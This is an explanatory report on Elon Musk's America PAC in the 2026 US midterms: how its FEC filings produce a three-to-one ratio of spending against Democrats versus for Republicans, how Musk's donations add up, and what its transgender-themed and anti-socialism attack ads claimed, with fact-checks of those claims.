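# America PAC's spending against Democratic Senate candidates in the 2026 US midterms

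## What America PAC is and who pays for it

America PAC is a US political committee that Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, founded in 2024 to help elect Donald Trump president. Nearly all of its money comes from Musk. In 2026 the group worked to elect Republicans in the November 3 midterms, in which Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. By October it had reported spending about three dollars against Democratic Senate candidates for every dollar in support of Republican ones.

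### Super PACs and what they must disclose

America PAC is a super PAC. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, calls these groups independent expenditure-only committees. According to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*, they may take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, labour unions and other political committees.

Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court decided SpeechNow.org v. FEC (USAFacts, *Super PAC definition*). Federal law caps gifts to candidates to prevent corruption. The court held that groups making only independent expenditures pose no such danger, so the government had no good reason to cap gifts to them (Congressional Research Service, *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*). An independent expenditure is money spent, without coordination with a candidate or party, on a message that expressly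 urges voters to elect or defeat a candidate.

A super PAC may not give money to candidates or parties, and it may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, as Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains. SpaceX, which does a great deal of work for the US government, therefore cannot give to America PAC, though Musk himself can.

Most of what the public knows about a super PAC's spending comes from one FEC form, Schedule E. For each independent expenditure, the committee lists the payee, the amount, the date the message went out, a short description of the purpose, and the candidate, and labels the spending as support or opposition. The FEC's *48-hour reports* gives the example of an imaginary committee, Delian PAC, which pays for one message supporting Martha Washington in a Virginia congressional primary and another opposing Frances Jones in the same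 race. If they were the only two candidates, both messages would help Washington, but the first would be labeled support and the second opposition. The committee chooses the label itself and must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent.

Up to the 20th day before an election, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report the spending within 48 hours of the message reaching the public. After that day, which was October 14 for the 2026 midterms, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*. Signed contracts count toward both thresholds, even before the committee pays. The committee must list the same expenditures again in its next regular report, so anyone who adds up every Schedule E will count them twice.

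Super PACs disclose donations more slowly than spending. They name donors only in their regular reports, and America PAC's last one before the vote also stopped at October 14. Voters could see within a day or two whom America PAC was attacking, but not who donated in the final three weeks. That delay explains much of the disagreement over how much Musk gave.

### From Trump's campaign to the midterms

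America PAC spent more than $260 million in 2024, according to *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (Isenstadt, 2026). The PAC says it knocked on more than 10 million doors in over half a dozen swing states. It also offered cash incentives, apparently to gather data on likely Trump voters. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC in April 2026 that a Musk company called United States of America Inc. had handled more than $81 million of these payments. The group argues in *CLC Alleges Musk Used Corporate Shell to Evade Federal Disclosure Rules* (2026) that the arrangement let Musk and America PAC avoid naming the recipients.

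In early 2025 Musk's political operation turned to a race for a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which Musk's side lost. America PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the second half of 2025 shows that the group raised $48.2 million over the whole year, all but $2.9 million of it by the end of June. Its independent expenditures for the year came to only $87,134. These are reported on Schedule E, which covers federal candidates, so spending on a state judge would not appear there. The group reported $37.4 million in operating costs and $12.7 million in "other disbursements", a category that includes non-federal donations. These totals show how much a super PAC can spend outside Schedule E, but not how much went to Wisconsin.

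Musk then fell out with Trump. He left the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort, in May 2025 after running it for about four months. He attacked the president's big tax and spending bill and suggested forming a third party. That May, he said of political spending, "I think I've done enough." But NOTUS found that he gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, on June 27, weeks after the quarrel.

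America PAC ended 2025 with $275,108 in the bank. In the first three months of 2026, it spent $1.6 million, none of it on independent expenditures, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

Isenstadt first reported on July 29, 2026, that Musk was reviving the group under Chris Young, his top political adviser. Young is also the group's treasurer and signs its FEC reports, and Andrew Romeo is its spokesman. The New York Times reported a budget of $100 million to $120 million for the new field programme, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk readies major midterm investment for Republicans ahead of November* (2026). The planned Senate targets were Alaska, Iowa, Maine, Michigan and Ohio, with North Carolina and Texas under discussion. The group's first 44 expenditures totalled $800,475.74 as of September 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's America PAC enters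 the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

Under the plan, America PAC would knock on doors, send mail and buy digital ads to reach conservatives who often skip non-presidential elections. Isenstadt reported that this would let other Republican groups concentrate on television.

Door-knocking also has a legal advantage. In March 2024 the FEC advised Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group, that the scripts and leaflets of a door-to-door canvass are not "public communications" under its coordination rules. An outside group can therefore plan a paid canvass with a campaign without the cost counting as a contribution to the candidate. Bulk mail and paid online ads are not exempt, so America PAC has to produce them without the campaigns' involvement if it wants to report them as independent expenditures.

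### What Musk gave, and when

Musk had already made large political donations before the revival. Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, counted almost $71 million by March 1, 2026, and the total was at least $90 million by the end of June, according to *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026). The donations included $10 million in January to support Nate Morris, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who later left the race for a job in the Trump administration. Musk also gave to two candidates for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Greg Abbott in Texas.

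The biggest cheques came in September and went to a different super PAC. On September 9 Musk gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main outside group for Senate Republicans. The next day the fund gave $75 million to a new entity called Texas PAC. Two weeks after the first gift Musk gave another $83 million, and the fund again passed on the same amount a day later. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026) matched the gifts to the transfers in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*. Texas PAC spent the money on advertising for Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee in Texas, including attacks on his Democratic opponent. None of this money passed through America PAC, so the three-to-one ratio excludes it.

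In mid-October, the Associated Press' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) put Musk's giving since July at more than $276 million, a figure Romeo confirmed. It included the $158 million for the Senate Leadership Fund, $76 million for America PAC and $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC, another pro-Paxton group.

America PAC's share jumped in the October filings. By October 14 Musk had given it about $216 million, along with $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund and $30 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, which backs House Republicans. These figures come from a New York Times analysis summarised in *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

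The Times's $216 million figure overstates the money for the midterms because it counts from January 1, 2025. It includes the $48.2 million that Musk gave America PAC in 2025, nearly all of which the group had spent by the end of that year. Subtracting that leaves about $168 million for 2026, which is well above the budget reported in July and about $90 million more than the Associated Press figure. Musk's modest giving in the spring can't account for much of that $90 million difference. Most of the extra money must have reached America PAC in early October or been missing from the numbers that Romeo confirmed.

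The post-election reports, due on December 3, covered the last weeks of funding. *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Musk made two more payments to America PAC totalling $37.8 million, plus $3.1 million in in-kind contributions (goods or services rather than cash) just after the vote. America PAC then refunded him $20 million. That puts Musk's net 2026 funding of the group between $185 million and $190 million. He told the DealBook Summit in November that "if I could rewind the clock, I would have spent less money."

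News organisations have published at least five totals for Musk's giving to all recipients, and these conflict less than they seem to. They include the Associated Press and Times figures, a count of federal filings in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026), a Bloomberg total quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), and the CNBC total in Porter.

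| Total | Reported by | What it counts | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $276 million | Associated Press, October 12 | Gifts since July 2026 | Everything earlier |
| $445.6 million | Mesa, after election day | Federal filings through October 14, including United States of America Inc. | Later gifts; groups that don't file with the FEC |
| $474 million | Stanciuc, November 2, from the New York Times | Disclosed federal and state gifts since January 2025 | Federal gifts after October 14; gifts to groups that keep donors secret |
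| $486 million | Political Wire, December 3, from Bloomberg | Gifts to candidates and committees, including the final days | Apparently the refund and some state-level gifts |
| $515 million | Porter, December 4, from CNBC | Apparently the Times total plus the final weeks | Apparently the refund |

The December totals, about $486 million and $515 million, appear to be the November totals of $445.6 million and $474 million plus the last $40.9 million. If Bloomberg and CNBC calculated them that way, neither subtracted the $20 million that America PAC sent back. Subtracting it gives about $466 million and $495 million. The "half a billion dollars" in the headlines is therefore slightly too high for disclosed gifts, though Musk's undisclosed gifts could easily make up the difference. Musk is the cycle's largest donor on any of these full-cycle counts. Mesa puts the next largest, Richard and Elizabeth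 Uihlein, at $150 million.

Musk is America PAC's only significant donor in the filings that cover 2025 and early 2026. All other donors combined gave $7,812 in 2025 and $68.50 in the first quarter of 2026. About $29 million of the 2025 total came from Musk through United States of America Inc., which Mesa describes as a nonprofit and America PAC reports as a partnership in its filings. The filings list these gifts under both the company and Musk but count them once in the totals.

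Money also moves through groups with ties to America PAC, and America PAC's own reports don't cover it. Moore (2026) reported in *‘Nonpolitical’ Voter Registration Group Gave $1.5 Million to GOP Super PAC* that one of these groups, the voter registration group Ready to Register, gave $1.5 million to a Republican super PAC.

### In what sense this is AI money

America PAC's filings list Musk's employer as Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX). SpaceX makes rockets and, since acquiring Musk's company xAI in February 2026, also develops AI, including the Grok chatbot. *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (MPR News, 2026) includes a photograph of Musk outside the White House on September 29, after a meeting on AI, with Trump and the AI industry leaders Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

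America PAC counts as an AI-industry-funded group if that means one whose money comes mainly from AI companies, their executives or their investors. It meets that definition through one donor, Elon Musk, whose fortune rests largely on cars and rockets and who gave his own money rather than a company's. Its declared purpose is also much broader than AI policy. Romeo and the Republican strategists who welcomed the group back in July talked about turnout and keeping control of Congress, whereas the OpenAI-linked and Anthropic-linked networks entered the same elections with AI regulation as their central concern.

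## How the three-to-one ratio is calculated

The three-to-one ratio is the Senate spending that America PAC had labelled as opposing Democrats by October 2026, divided by the Senate spending it had labelled as supporting Republicans. At that ratio, 75 cents of every dollar the PAC reported for Senate races went to opposing Democrats.

The figure is rounded, and the totals behind it were still growing. News reports from September show spending shifting towards opposition, but most combine supporting and opposing spending into one sum per race. They help explain how the ratio could reach three to one, but they can't confirm the October figure or break it down by state.

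### From the filings to a ratio

Each line of Schedule E names one candidate. If a message concerns two candidates, the committee divides the cost and enters two lines. America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2024) for September 16, 2024, lists a $351,100 payment to Arena Mail & Digital for printing and postage as $175,550 under Donald Trump and $175,550 under Kamala Harris.

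The Senate ratio is the total for one label divided by the total for the other, using every line that names a Senate candidate and counting each expenditure only once, even if it also appears in a regular report. Counting every line twice would double the dollar totals without changing the ratio, but counting only some lines twice could distort it. In mid-October, for example, a count that included duplicates would repeat the August and September spending but not the newest ads, which would give too much weight to the older mix of messages. A final ratio also needs the post-election report.

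The running total on each line can also mislead. In the September 2024 report, the Trump and Harris lines both show $55,234,458.88, which was everything the group had reported spending on the presidential race that year under both labels. The figure therefore doesn't show how the spending was split between them.

A search for America PAC's filings, which are under FEC number C00879510, can also turn up those of a different group, the American Political Action Committee (2026), number C99002396. That group reported small television buys in August 2026 naming the Democratic Senate candidates James Talarico of Texas and Graham Platner of Maine.

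### An even start in August

America PAC disclosed its first midterm spending on September 2. *Elon Musk's Super PAC Dumped $800K Into Battleground Races in August* (Martinez, 2026) reports that most of the money went to competitive Senate races. The filing covered August 18 to 31, plus two outlays planned for September 10.

The 44 items came to $800,475.74, an average of about $18,200 each. They ranged from $500 for Representative Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey to about $123,000 for Ken Paxton in Texas, the Washington Examiner reported. The group listed the purpose of every item as "printing." The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk boosts GOP spending advantage with return as 2026 juggernaut* describes the spending as apparent mail advertising in 15 House and Senate races. Mail therefore accounted for 100 percent of the spending and digital for none.

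The table combines the Senate amounts from Martinez, the Washington Examiner, The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms* (a Reuters story), and CNN's *Elon Musk’s super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms* (2026).

| Senate race | Reported amount | For the Republican | Against the Democrat | Digital / mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $247,595 | About $123,800 (Paxton) | About $123,800 (Talarico) | 0% / 100% |
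| Maine | About $170,000 | Reported as support for Susan Collins | Not reported separately | 0% / 100% |
| New Hampshire | More than $90,000 | Not reported separately | More than $90,000 (Chris Pappas) | 0% / 100% |
| Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | Less than $300,000 together | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 0% / 100% |

The upper limit for Iowa, Michigan and Ohio is what remains of the $800,475.74 after subtracting spending on the other three races. This is higher than the actual total for the three states, because the remainder also includes House spending.

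Texas is the only race here with both support and opposition labels, and its ratio was exactly one to one. Much of the press coverage did not reflect this split. Wheeler, writing in the Daily Wire, described the full $247,595 as support for Paxton, as did Martinez, who rounded the figure. CBS News' *Elon Musk-backed super PAC reports $800,000 in first burst of midterm spending* described the whole filing as spending to support Republicans. These are reasonable descriptions of whom the money was meant to help, but half of the Texas money was labeled as opposition. The Maine figure may also combine the two labels, so it would be a mistake to count all $170,000 as support.

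In New Hampshire, America PAC paid for materials opposing Pappas, a congressman who had not yet won the Democratic primary. His campaign manager treated this as support for a Republican, saying Musk was trying to buy the seat for John Sununu, whom Pappas expected to face. In a two-party race, opposing the Democrat and supporting the Republican usually both help the Republican. The ratio shows how the group split its spending between these two approaches and doesn't measure how much help Republicans received.

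### House races and missing states

The three-to-one ratio covers only the Senate. More than $700,000 of the spending in the first filing went to Senate races, which left at most about $100,000 for the House. CNN listed House races in New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia but did not separate spending for candidates from spending against them. The House spending was too small, and reported in too little detail, to show whether it had a similar balance.

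America PAC entered most of the Senate contests that drew national attention. In September, Fortune (2026) described Iowa and Texas as new opportunities for Democrats, and Michigan and Maine as states where their prospects had become less clear. America PAC was active in all four states.

North Carolina, which Musk's team had been considering in July, is the most notable absence from CNN's list of early Senate spending and from the four states where the group launched its first digital attacks. Georgia, which Trump won in 2024 and where the Democrat Jon Ossoff was defending his seat, is also missing from both lists. The lists date from the first days of the campaign and do not rule out later spending.

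### How attack-only ads change the balance

The balance changed within days of the first filing. By September 5, America PAC had spent $1.4 million on digital media and printing against Talarico, according to The Texas Tribune. Axios' *Musk's PAC goes big on trans attack ads* (2026) reported on September 9 that new online and streaming ads attacked Talarico, Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Josh Turek in Iowa and Mary Peltola in Alaska.

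A small calculation shows why such ads move the ratio so quickly. Suppose the group spends M dollars on mail that it divides evenly between the two labels, and A dollars on ads that it labels entirely as opposition. Support is then M/2 and opposition is M/2 + A, which gives:

ratio = (M/2 + A) ÷ (M/2) = 1 + 2A/M

The ratio is one when there are no attack-only ads and three when A equals M. In this simple model, a group can therefore reach three to one by spending half its money on evenly divided mail and half on attack-only ads. In Texas, the first filing listed about $123,800 each for support and opposition. One attack-only buy of $247,595 would have raised opposition to about $371,400 and left support unchanged, making the ratio exactly three to one.

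The actual shift in Texas may have been much sharper. The ratio there could have been as high as about 11 to one on September 5, if the Tribune's $1.4 million includes only spending labelled as opposition and support had not grown since August. But some of the new money went to printing, and if the group kept dividing its mail evenly, support would have risen too, making the ratio lower.

America PAC's spending on the Texas race reached $2.6 million by September 12 and $5.2 million by September 21, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Musk's Money Is Back in Texas, Quieter This Time* (2026), an automated digest of news coverage. Neither total separates spending against Talarico from spending for Paxton. If at least $1.4 million of the September 12 total was spent against Talarico, the Texas ratio on that date was between 1.2 and 20 to one. A ratio of exactly three to one on September 21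 would have meant $3.9 million against Talarico and $1.3 million for Paxton.

The national ratio pools spending from every Senate race, so the races with the most spending influence it most. Texas received 31 percent of all the money in the first filing, more than any other contest. A pooled ratio of three to one could come from similar spending everywhere, or from heavy attacks in a few states and evenly divided mail in the rest. The September reports fit the second pattern better, since the first digital attacks ran in only four states. By September 22 the group's attack ads had targeted five Democratic Senate candidates, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's massive Senate ad blitz caught doctoring quotes and twisting votes* (2026).

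The Advocate described Musk's early midterm spending as focused almost exclusively on attacks over transgender rights. That may be true of the first digital ads, but not of the August mail, at least in Texas, where half of the money was labeled as support.

The cut-off date also matters, because a ratio based on spending through September would leave out whatever America PAC bought with the money it received in October. Musk gave the group $76 million between July and September and about the same again in the first half of October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Musk's $76 Million* (2026). The second sum probably explains most of the gap between the Associated Press and New York Times figures for his gifts to the group.

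### The same group's labels in 2024

By October 28, 2024, America PAC had reported spending about $65.5 million supporting Trump and about $55.6 million opposing Harris and Joe Biden in the presidential race, according to FactCheck.org's *America PAC* (2024). That is 85 cents of opposition for every dollar of support. Opposition made up 46 percent of the spending labelled as support or opposition, compared with 75 percent at the ratio reported for Senate races in 2026.

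The group probably shifted somewhat from promoting Republicans to attacking Democrats, but the 2024 filings suggest another reason for the near-even totals, which is that the group often split a single expense in two. It did this with the Trump and Harris mailing described above, and also with other work such as canvassing. On November 4, 2024, America PAC reported $80,000 for canvassing, with $40,000 under each presidential candidate. A group that split every expense this way would show a ratio of exactly one to one, whatever its message to voters.

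The group also divided digital spending between candidates. In October 2024 America PAC split a $53,858 digital buy in Alaska's House race evenly, entering $26,929 each under the Republican Nick Begich and the Democrat Mary Peltola. Two years later, the group attacked Peltola online when she ran for the Senate. So the move from mail to digital cannot by itself explain the higher ratio in 2026. Either the group made more ads that dealt only with the Democrat, or it changed how it labelled similar ads.

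The choice greatly affects the ratio. Suppose the group spends $100 on Senate races, with $50 going to mail divided evenly between support and opposition and $50 to digital ads counted only as opposition. That is $75 of opposition and $25 of support, a ratio of three to one. If the group had divided the digital ads evenly, as it did in Alaska in 2024, the ratio would be one to one. An even division can be proper when an ad praises one candidate and criticises the other, but it is a coarse measure of content, because a mailer with one line of praise and a page of criticism may still be recorded as half support.

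The 2026 figure also combines several Senate races with different opponents, while a presidential campaign concerns one pair of candidates for most of its length. In 2024 the group relied heavily on canvassers, whose work it could divide evenly between Trump and Harris. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the reported mix changed, but weaker evidence that the messages became three or four times as negative.

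### Money outside the ratio

Voter registration work can cost a great deal without affecting the ratio, because an ad or text message that only urges people to register is not an independent expenditure. Political Wire's *Elon Musk’s PAC Is Spreading Inaccurate Voting Info* (2026) quotes a CNN report that election officials in Colorado and Washington state had publicly warned about inaccurate information from America PAC. Washington had no regularly scheduled Senate election in 2026, so any outreach there would fall outside a Senate ratio even if it favoured a candidate.

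America PAC can report canvassing on Schedule E, as its 2024 filings show. But if the group plans a canvass with a campaign, which the FEC's 2024 advice allows, the cost is no longer an independent expenditure. Canvassing was a main part of the plan that Isenstadt reported, so the amount missing from the independent expenditure total could be large.

Adding canvassing would lower the ratio even if the spending were divided evenly between support and opposition, as in 2024. In a hypothetical case where Schedule E shows $75 million of opposition and $25 million of support, adding $100 million of evenly divided canvassing would bring the totals to $125 million and $75 million. The ratio would fall from three to about 1.7 with no change in advertising.

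Spending outside the usual labels can be large. America PAC reported more than $81 million in 2024 incentive payments, cited in the Campaign Legal Center complaint, as in-kind contributions from United States of America Inc. That amount equals about two-thirds of the spending for Trump and against his opponents that the group had reported by October 28, 2024.

In Texas, America PAC's ratio covers only a small part of what Musk paid for. The group had spent $5.2 million on the race by September 21, about one-thirtieth of the $158 million that Texas PAC received that month.

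## What the attack ads said and whom they were meant to reach

The digital ads that shifted America PAC's spending towards opposing candidates in September were almost all about transgender issues. The group ran them online and on streaming services against Sherrod Brown, a former senator trying to win back a seat in Ohio; Josh Turek, a state representative in Iowa; James Talarico, a state representative in Texas; and Mary Peltola, a former congresswoman in Alaska. By September 11 it was running similar ads against Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan.

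The ads were cheap by the group's standards. Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026), in *The lie dominating Musk's 2026 political ads*, put their cost across the five states at about $1 million between September 5 and 21, with more than half spent in Texas. The Texas ads cost roughly a tenth of what America PAC had by then reported spending on that race. The group's reported budget for its whole midterm programme was $100 million, a figure that *Elon Musk’s PAC Drops $100 Million On Anti-Trans Ads Targeting Dems* (baum, 2026) wrongly attributes to this push.

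### The claims and the votes behind them

The ads' most serious charge was that the candidates supported sex-change surgery for children, usually at taxpayers' expense. Legum and colleagues cite a 2024 Harvard study that found little or no such surgery among transgender minors in the United States. The broader medical term, gender-affirming care, also covers puberty blockers and hormone therapy.

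America PAC mostly inferred the charge from votes against broader bills, and the ads did not explain that inference. A legislator may oppose a bill that bans several treatments, or one that funds whole state departments, without supporting everything the bill would stop.

In Texas, an ad's narrator said that Talarico had voted "for taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids," according to The Advocate's *Elon Musk’s PAC makes transgender people its multi-million-dollar midterm target*. The claim was based on his 2023 vote against Senate Bill 14, which banned surgery for minors along with other gender-affirming care. Talarico called the bill overly broad and supported an amendment that would have limited it to surgery, Legum and colleagues report. Texas already barred Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, from paying for such operations even for adults, and defeating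 the bill would not have changed that. In September Talarico told Fox News that he would "absolutely" support a nationwide ban on surgery for minors.

The same narrator said that Talarico "believes there are six genders," which is much closer to something he said. Talarico had once claimed there are six "biological sexes," and the conservative group Win It Back PAC turned the remark into "6 genders" in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP torches James Talarico in new ad* (2026). A separate 15-second spot from America PAC showed a transgender athlete dunking on women on a basketball court.

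The Ohio ad made a similar charge and reminded viewers that Brown lost in 2024. The narrator said, over scenes of distressed female athletes, that Ohio "fired" Brown for putting "the trans agenda" ahead of the state's values. Wheeler's *Elon Musk’s PAC Reignites Culture War Fight In Battleground Races* also quotes the narrator accusing Brown of voting to let "biological men" play women's sports and of backing taxpayer-funded sex changes for children.

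The fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined similar versions of both accusations two years earlier, when the Senate Leadership Fund made them. It rated the sports claim False in *Republican super PAC twists Democratic Sen. Sherrod Brown’s votes on transgender athletes* (Richardson, 2024). Brown had voted against two failed amendments that would have taken federal funding from schools and colleges that let transgender girls and women compete on teams matching their gender identity. It would have been accurate to say that Brown opposed using federal funding to force schools to bar these athletes from those teams, and some Ohio voters might well have held that against him.

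*Senate Republicans stretch Sherrod Brown's comments on gender-affirming care* (Richardson, 2024) gave the medical claim a slightly milder rating, Mostly False. The claim stems from a 2023 interview about a bill from JD Vance, then a senator, that would have made it a felony to provide gender-affirming care to minors. Brown said that a child's health care decisions belong to the child, the family and their doctors. America PAC's version added public funding, which was not in the claim PolitiFact checked and which Brown did not endorse in that interview. Brown had replied to the earlier attacks with an ad in which, The Advocate reported, he agreed with Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, that sports leagues should decide who competes.

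In Iowa, one ad's narrator said that Turek "voted to spend our tax dollars on sex change surgeries for children." In fact, he voted in 2025 against House File 1049, a budget bill for the state's health and veterans departments. One provision barred Medicaid from paying for gender-affirming surgery but did not mention minors. Iowa had already outlawed such surgery for minors in 2023, so the state could not have paid for it even if the budget bill had failed. Turek was on leave for the 2023 vote. His campaign says he opposes surgery for minors.

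In June, PolitiFact rated False a "sex changes for kids" claim about Turek in an ad by his Republican opponent, Ashley Hinson (McCullough, 2026). That ad relied on a different law, about when schools must tell parents that a pupil wants to use another name or pronoun, so the rating doesn't settle whether America PAC's claim is true. However, Hinson's campaign also cited the Medicaid vote in its defence.

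The Iowa ad also said Turek voted to let "biological men" into girls' locker rooms and bathrooms. The claim is based on his 2023 vote against a law that bans people from using school bathrooms and locker rooms that don't match their sex at birth, as News From The States reported when the Senate Leadership Fund made the same attack. His campaign replied that five Republicans had also voted no, and that he objected to putting disabled people and their opposite-sex caregivers at legal risk for entering a public restroom.

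baum cites an Alaska ad in Meta's public archive in which America PAC claimed that Peltola wants "your daughter to share a bathroom with a man." In *Republican Ads Distort the Facts in Claiming Democratic Support for 'Sex Changes'* (2026), FactCheck.org traced another group's ads about Peltola to her votes in Congress on amendments about gender-affirming medication and surgery. Those votes concern medical care and do not support the bathroom claim.

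All four campaigns disputed the claims, according to The Advocate. Legum and colleagues write that none of the candidates under attack supports these surgeries for minors. That is well documented for Talarico and Turek but less clear for El-Sayed. PolitiFact's *Why Republicans are focusing on transgender issues in competitive 2026 campaigns* (McCullough, 2026) reports that the ads accused him of promoting "sex changes for minors" and that he had said a single-payer health system should cover gender-affirming care for minors. He didn't single out surgery, but of the five he came closest to the position in the ads. His campaign replied by accusing Musk of trying to buy a Senate seat and did not argue the point.

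### Why a turnout campaign attacks, and why it avoids television

America PAC wanted to turn out conservatives who usually skip midterms, rather than run what Axios calls a traditional persuasion campaign. Wheeler describes the Trump campaign's 2024 version of this strategy as both raising Republican turnout and drawing independents away from Democrats.

The Ohio ad fits the turnout plan well. Its narrator addresses people who helped remove Brown in 2024 and tells them, "Make sure you vote this year." In the lines Wheeler quotes, the narrator never mentions Jon Husted, the Republican senator Brown was challenging. That makes sense if viewers already prefer Husted, because praising him would add little. They mainly need a reason to think the election matters, and the prospect of Brown's return may provide one. Leaving Husted out also means that a committee would naturally label the ad's whole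 cost as opposition.

A voter who switches from the Democrat to the Republican changes the margin by two votes, while a Republican who votes instead of staying home changes it by one. A turnout campaign is therefore the better investment only if absent supporters are more than twice as easy to get to the polls as the other side's voters are to convert. Musk's team was betting that they were, in a year when Trump's low approval, high prices and the Iran war made it hard to win over Democratic voters.

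America PAC chose its advertising channels based on whom it wanted to reach. In August, it ran Facebook and Instagram ads in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire that urged people to register. NBC News reviewed Meta's political ad data and found that the ads targeted "specific lists of people," according to Political Wire (2026).

List targeting usually begins with a state's voter file, which records the elections each person voted in but not whom they chose. The advertiser picks out people who appear to be Republicans and have missed recent midterms, then uploads their details to a platform, which matches them to accounts and shows the ads to the account holders. Streaming services offer similar matching, so two neighbours watching the same programme can see different ads. Streaming ads appear on television sets, which may be why some reports put the September ads on "the airwaves".

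Broadcast television can't separate voters in this way. If one viewer in ten is a Republican who tends to skip midterms, a broadcast ad reaches ten people for every one the group wants. Targeted advertising is then the better buy unless each view costs more than ten times as much. A broadcast ad would also reach Democrats, and an attack on their candidate might prompt some of them to vote.

Targeting also lets a group use a theme that most voters rank low. Axios noted that the economy dominated voters' concerns and transgender issues barely registered. But majorities lean towards the Republican position on the specific policies. McCullough cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 69 percent of adults said transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth sex, and Pew data showing that 56 percent support a ban on transition-related care for minors. A Fox News poll, however, found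 that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans on transgender issues by 13 points. A group that shows its ads mainly to likely Republicans can benefit from the agreement on policy without exposing many other voters to a subject on which they trust Democrats more.

Andrew Flores, a political scientist at American University, told McCullough that the ads might mobilise people on the margins but that it was unclear whether they were swaying anyone.

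In Texas, MAGA Inc., the Trump super PAC, instead spent its opening $10 million on television and digital ads that focused on taxes and the cost of living. PBS reported that two of the ads portrayed Talarico as seeking broad tax increases, although the increases he has favoured are for wealthier households. The ads also promoted tax breaks that Paxton proposed, including one for first-time homebuyers. Swing voters were more likely to care about these subjects, and television ads would reach them.

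### How the theme compared with other Republican ads

Transgender issues were much less prominent in other Republican Senate advertising when America PAC's ads appeared, according to AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that records the issues raised in television ads, had found the same thing in August.

The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) covers local broadcast ads from January 2025 to August 2, 2026. The table gives the share of pro-Republican airings that mentioned each issue.

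| Issue | Senate races | House races |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 37.7% | 40.2% |
| Policing and racial violence | 36.1% | 24.0% |
| Crime | 27.6% | 15.7% |
| Taxes | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| Cost of living | 10.0% | 19.4% |
| LGBTQ issues | Below 8.8% | 13.9% |

The researchers give no exact Senate figure for LGBTQ issues, but the topic is not among their 15 most common, the last of which appeared in 8.8 percent of airings. They add that the Senate rate was lower than in 2024. America PAC's ads therefore differed from its own party's Senate ads, at least those on television. The count excludes digital and streaming ads, the kinds America PAC was running, and includes many primary ads in which Republicans attacked one another.

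Ads about transgender athletes and medical care for minors were more common in some contested states than they were nationally. McCullough found that they had become commonplace in Georgia, Iowa, Ohio and Texas by the end of August.

The rest of the party then began running similar ads. FactCheck.org searched AdImpact's database for ads containing the words "sex change" and found more than 200 since August 1, costing more than $100 million. Senate races accounted for over $77 million of that as of October 12. Three days later the Senate figure was $84.5 million, according to *FactCheck.org Finds Republican Ads Distort Facts on Transgender Care for Minors* (2026). These sums include the full price of any ad that uses the phrase, even if most of the ad is about something else. Still, they far exceed the roughly $1 million that America PAC had spent on its transgender ads by September 21.

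Some of the larger sums were also Musk's money. FactCheck.org names the Senate Leadership Fund as the sponsor of the ads against Brown in Ohio. In Texas the sponsor was Texas PAC, which the fund had funded with sums matching Musk's September gifts. Its ads accused Talarico of supporting taxpayer-funded surgery on young children and cited his vote against the 2023 ban on gender-affirming care, as America PAC's did. So Musk was paying for the same message in Texas through two groups, one that targeted likely Republicans and another that had far more money to spend on advertising.

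### From transgender issues to socialism

America PAC's messages broadened before election day. The fullest account of the later ads is *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma, 2026), published on November 3 by Oligarch Watch, a newsletter sharply critical of Musk. The article links to several of the ads in Meta's archive.

Socialism had become the main charge in the ads that Ecarma describes. In Michigan, the group warned that "the socialists are running up the score" and that America could not afford to lose to El-Sayed. In Pennsylvania, it used identical videos against two Democratic House candidates, Bob Brooks and Janelle Stelson, with a narrator warning of "a socialist America" with open borders. Brooks is a retired firefighter whose platform promises to secure the border. The group, which has a single billionaire donor, also changed its attack on Peltola, claiming in one ad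 that she "works for liberal billionaires."

America PAC had hinted at the idea of the dangerous radical before its later ads. In early September, while its first ads were about gender, it was already posting on X that Talarico was "running from his radical past," The Texas Tribune reported. The transgender ads may also have continued alongside the later ones.

The appeals to vote became blunter. "You haven't voted yet. We know," a narrator said in one Michigan ad, before warning viewers that their neighbours would know they "didn't vote to stop Abdul El-Sayed." The threat has some basis, because voter files show who has voted, and campaigns can track early and postal ballots as election offices record them. The ad only works when it is targeted using a list of voters, because most viewers on broadcast television would either have voted already or support the other side.

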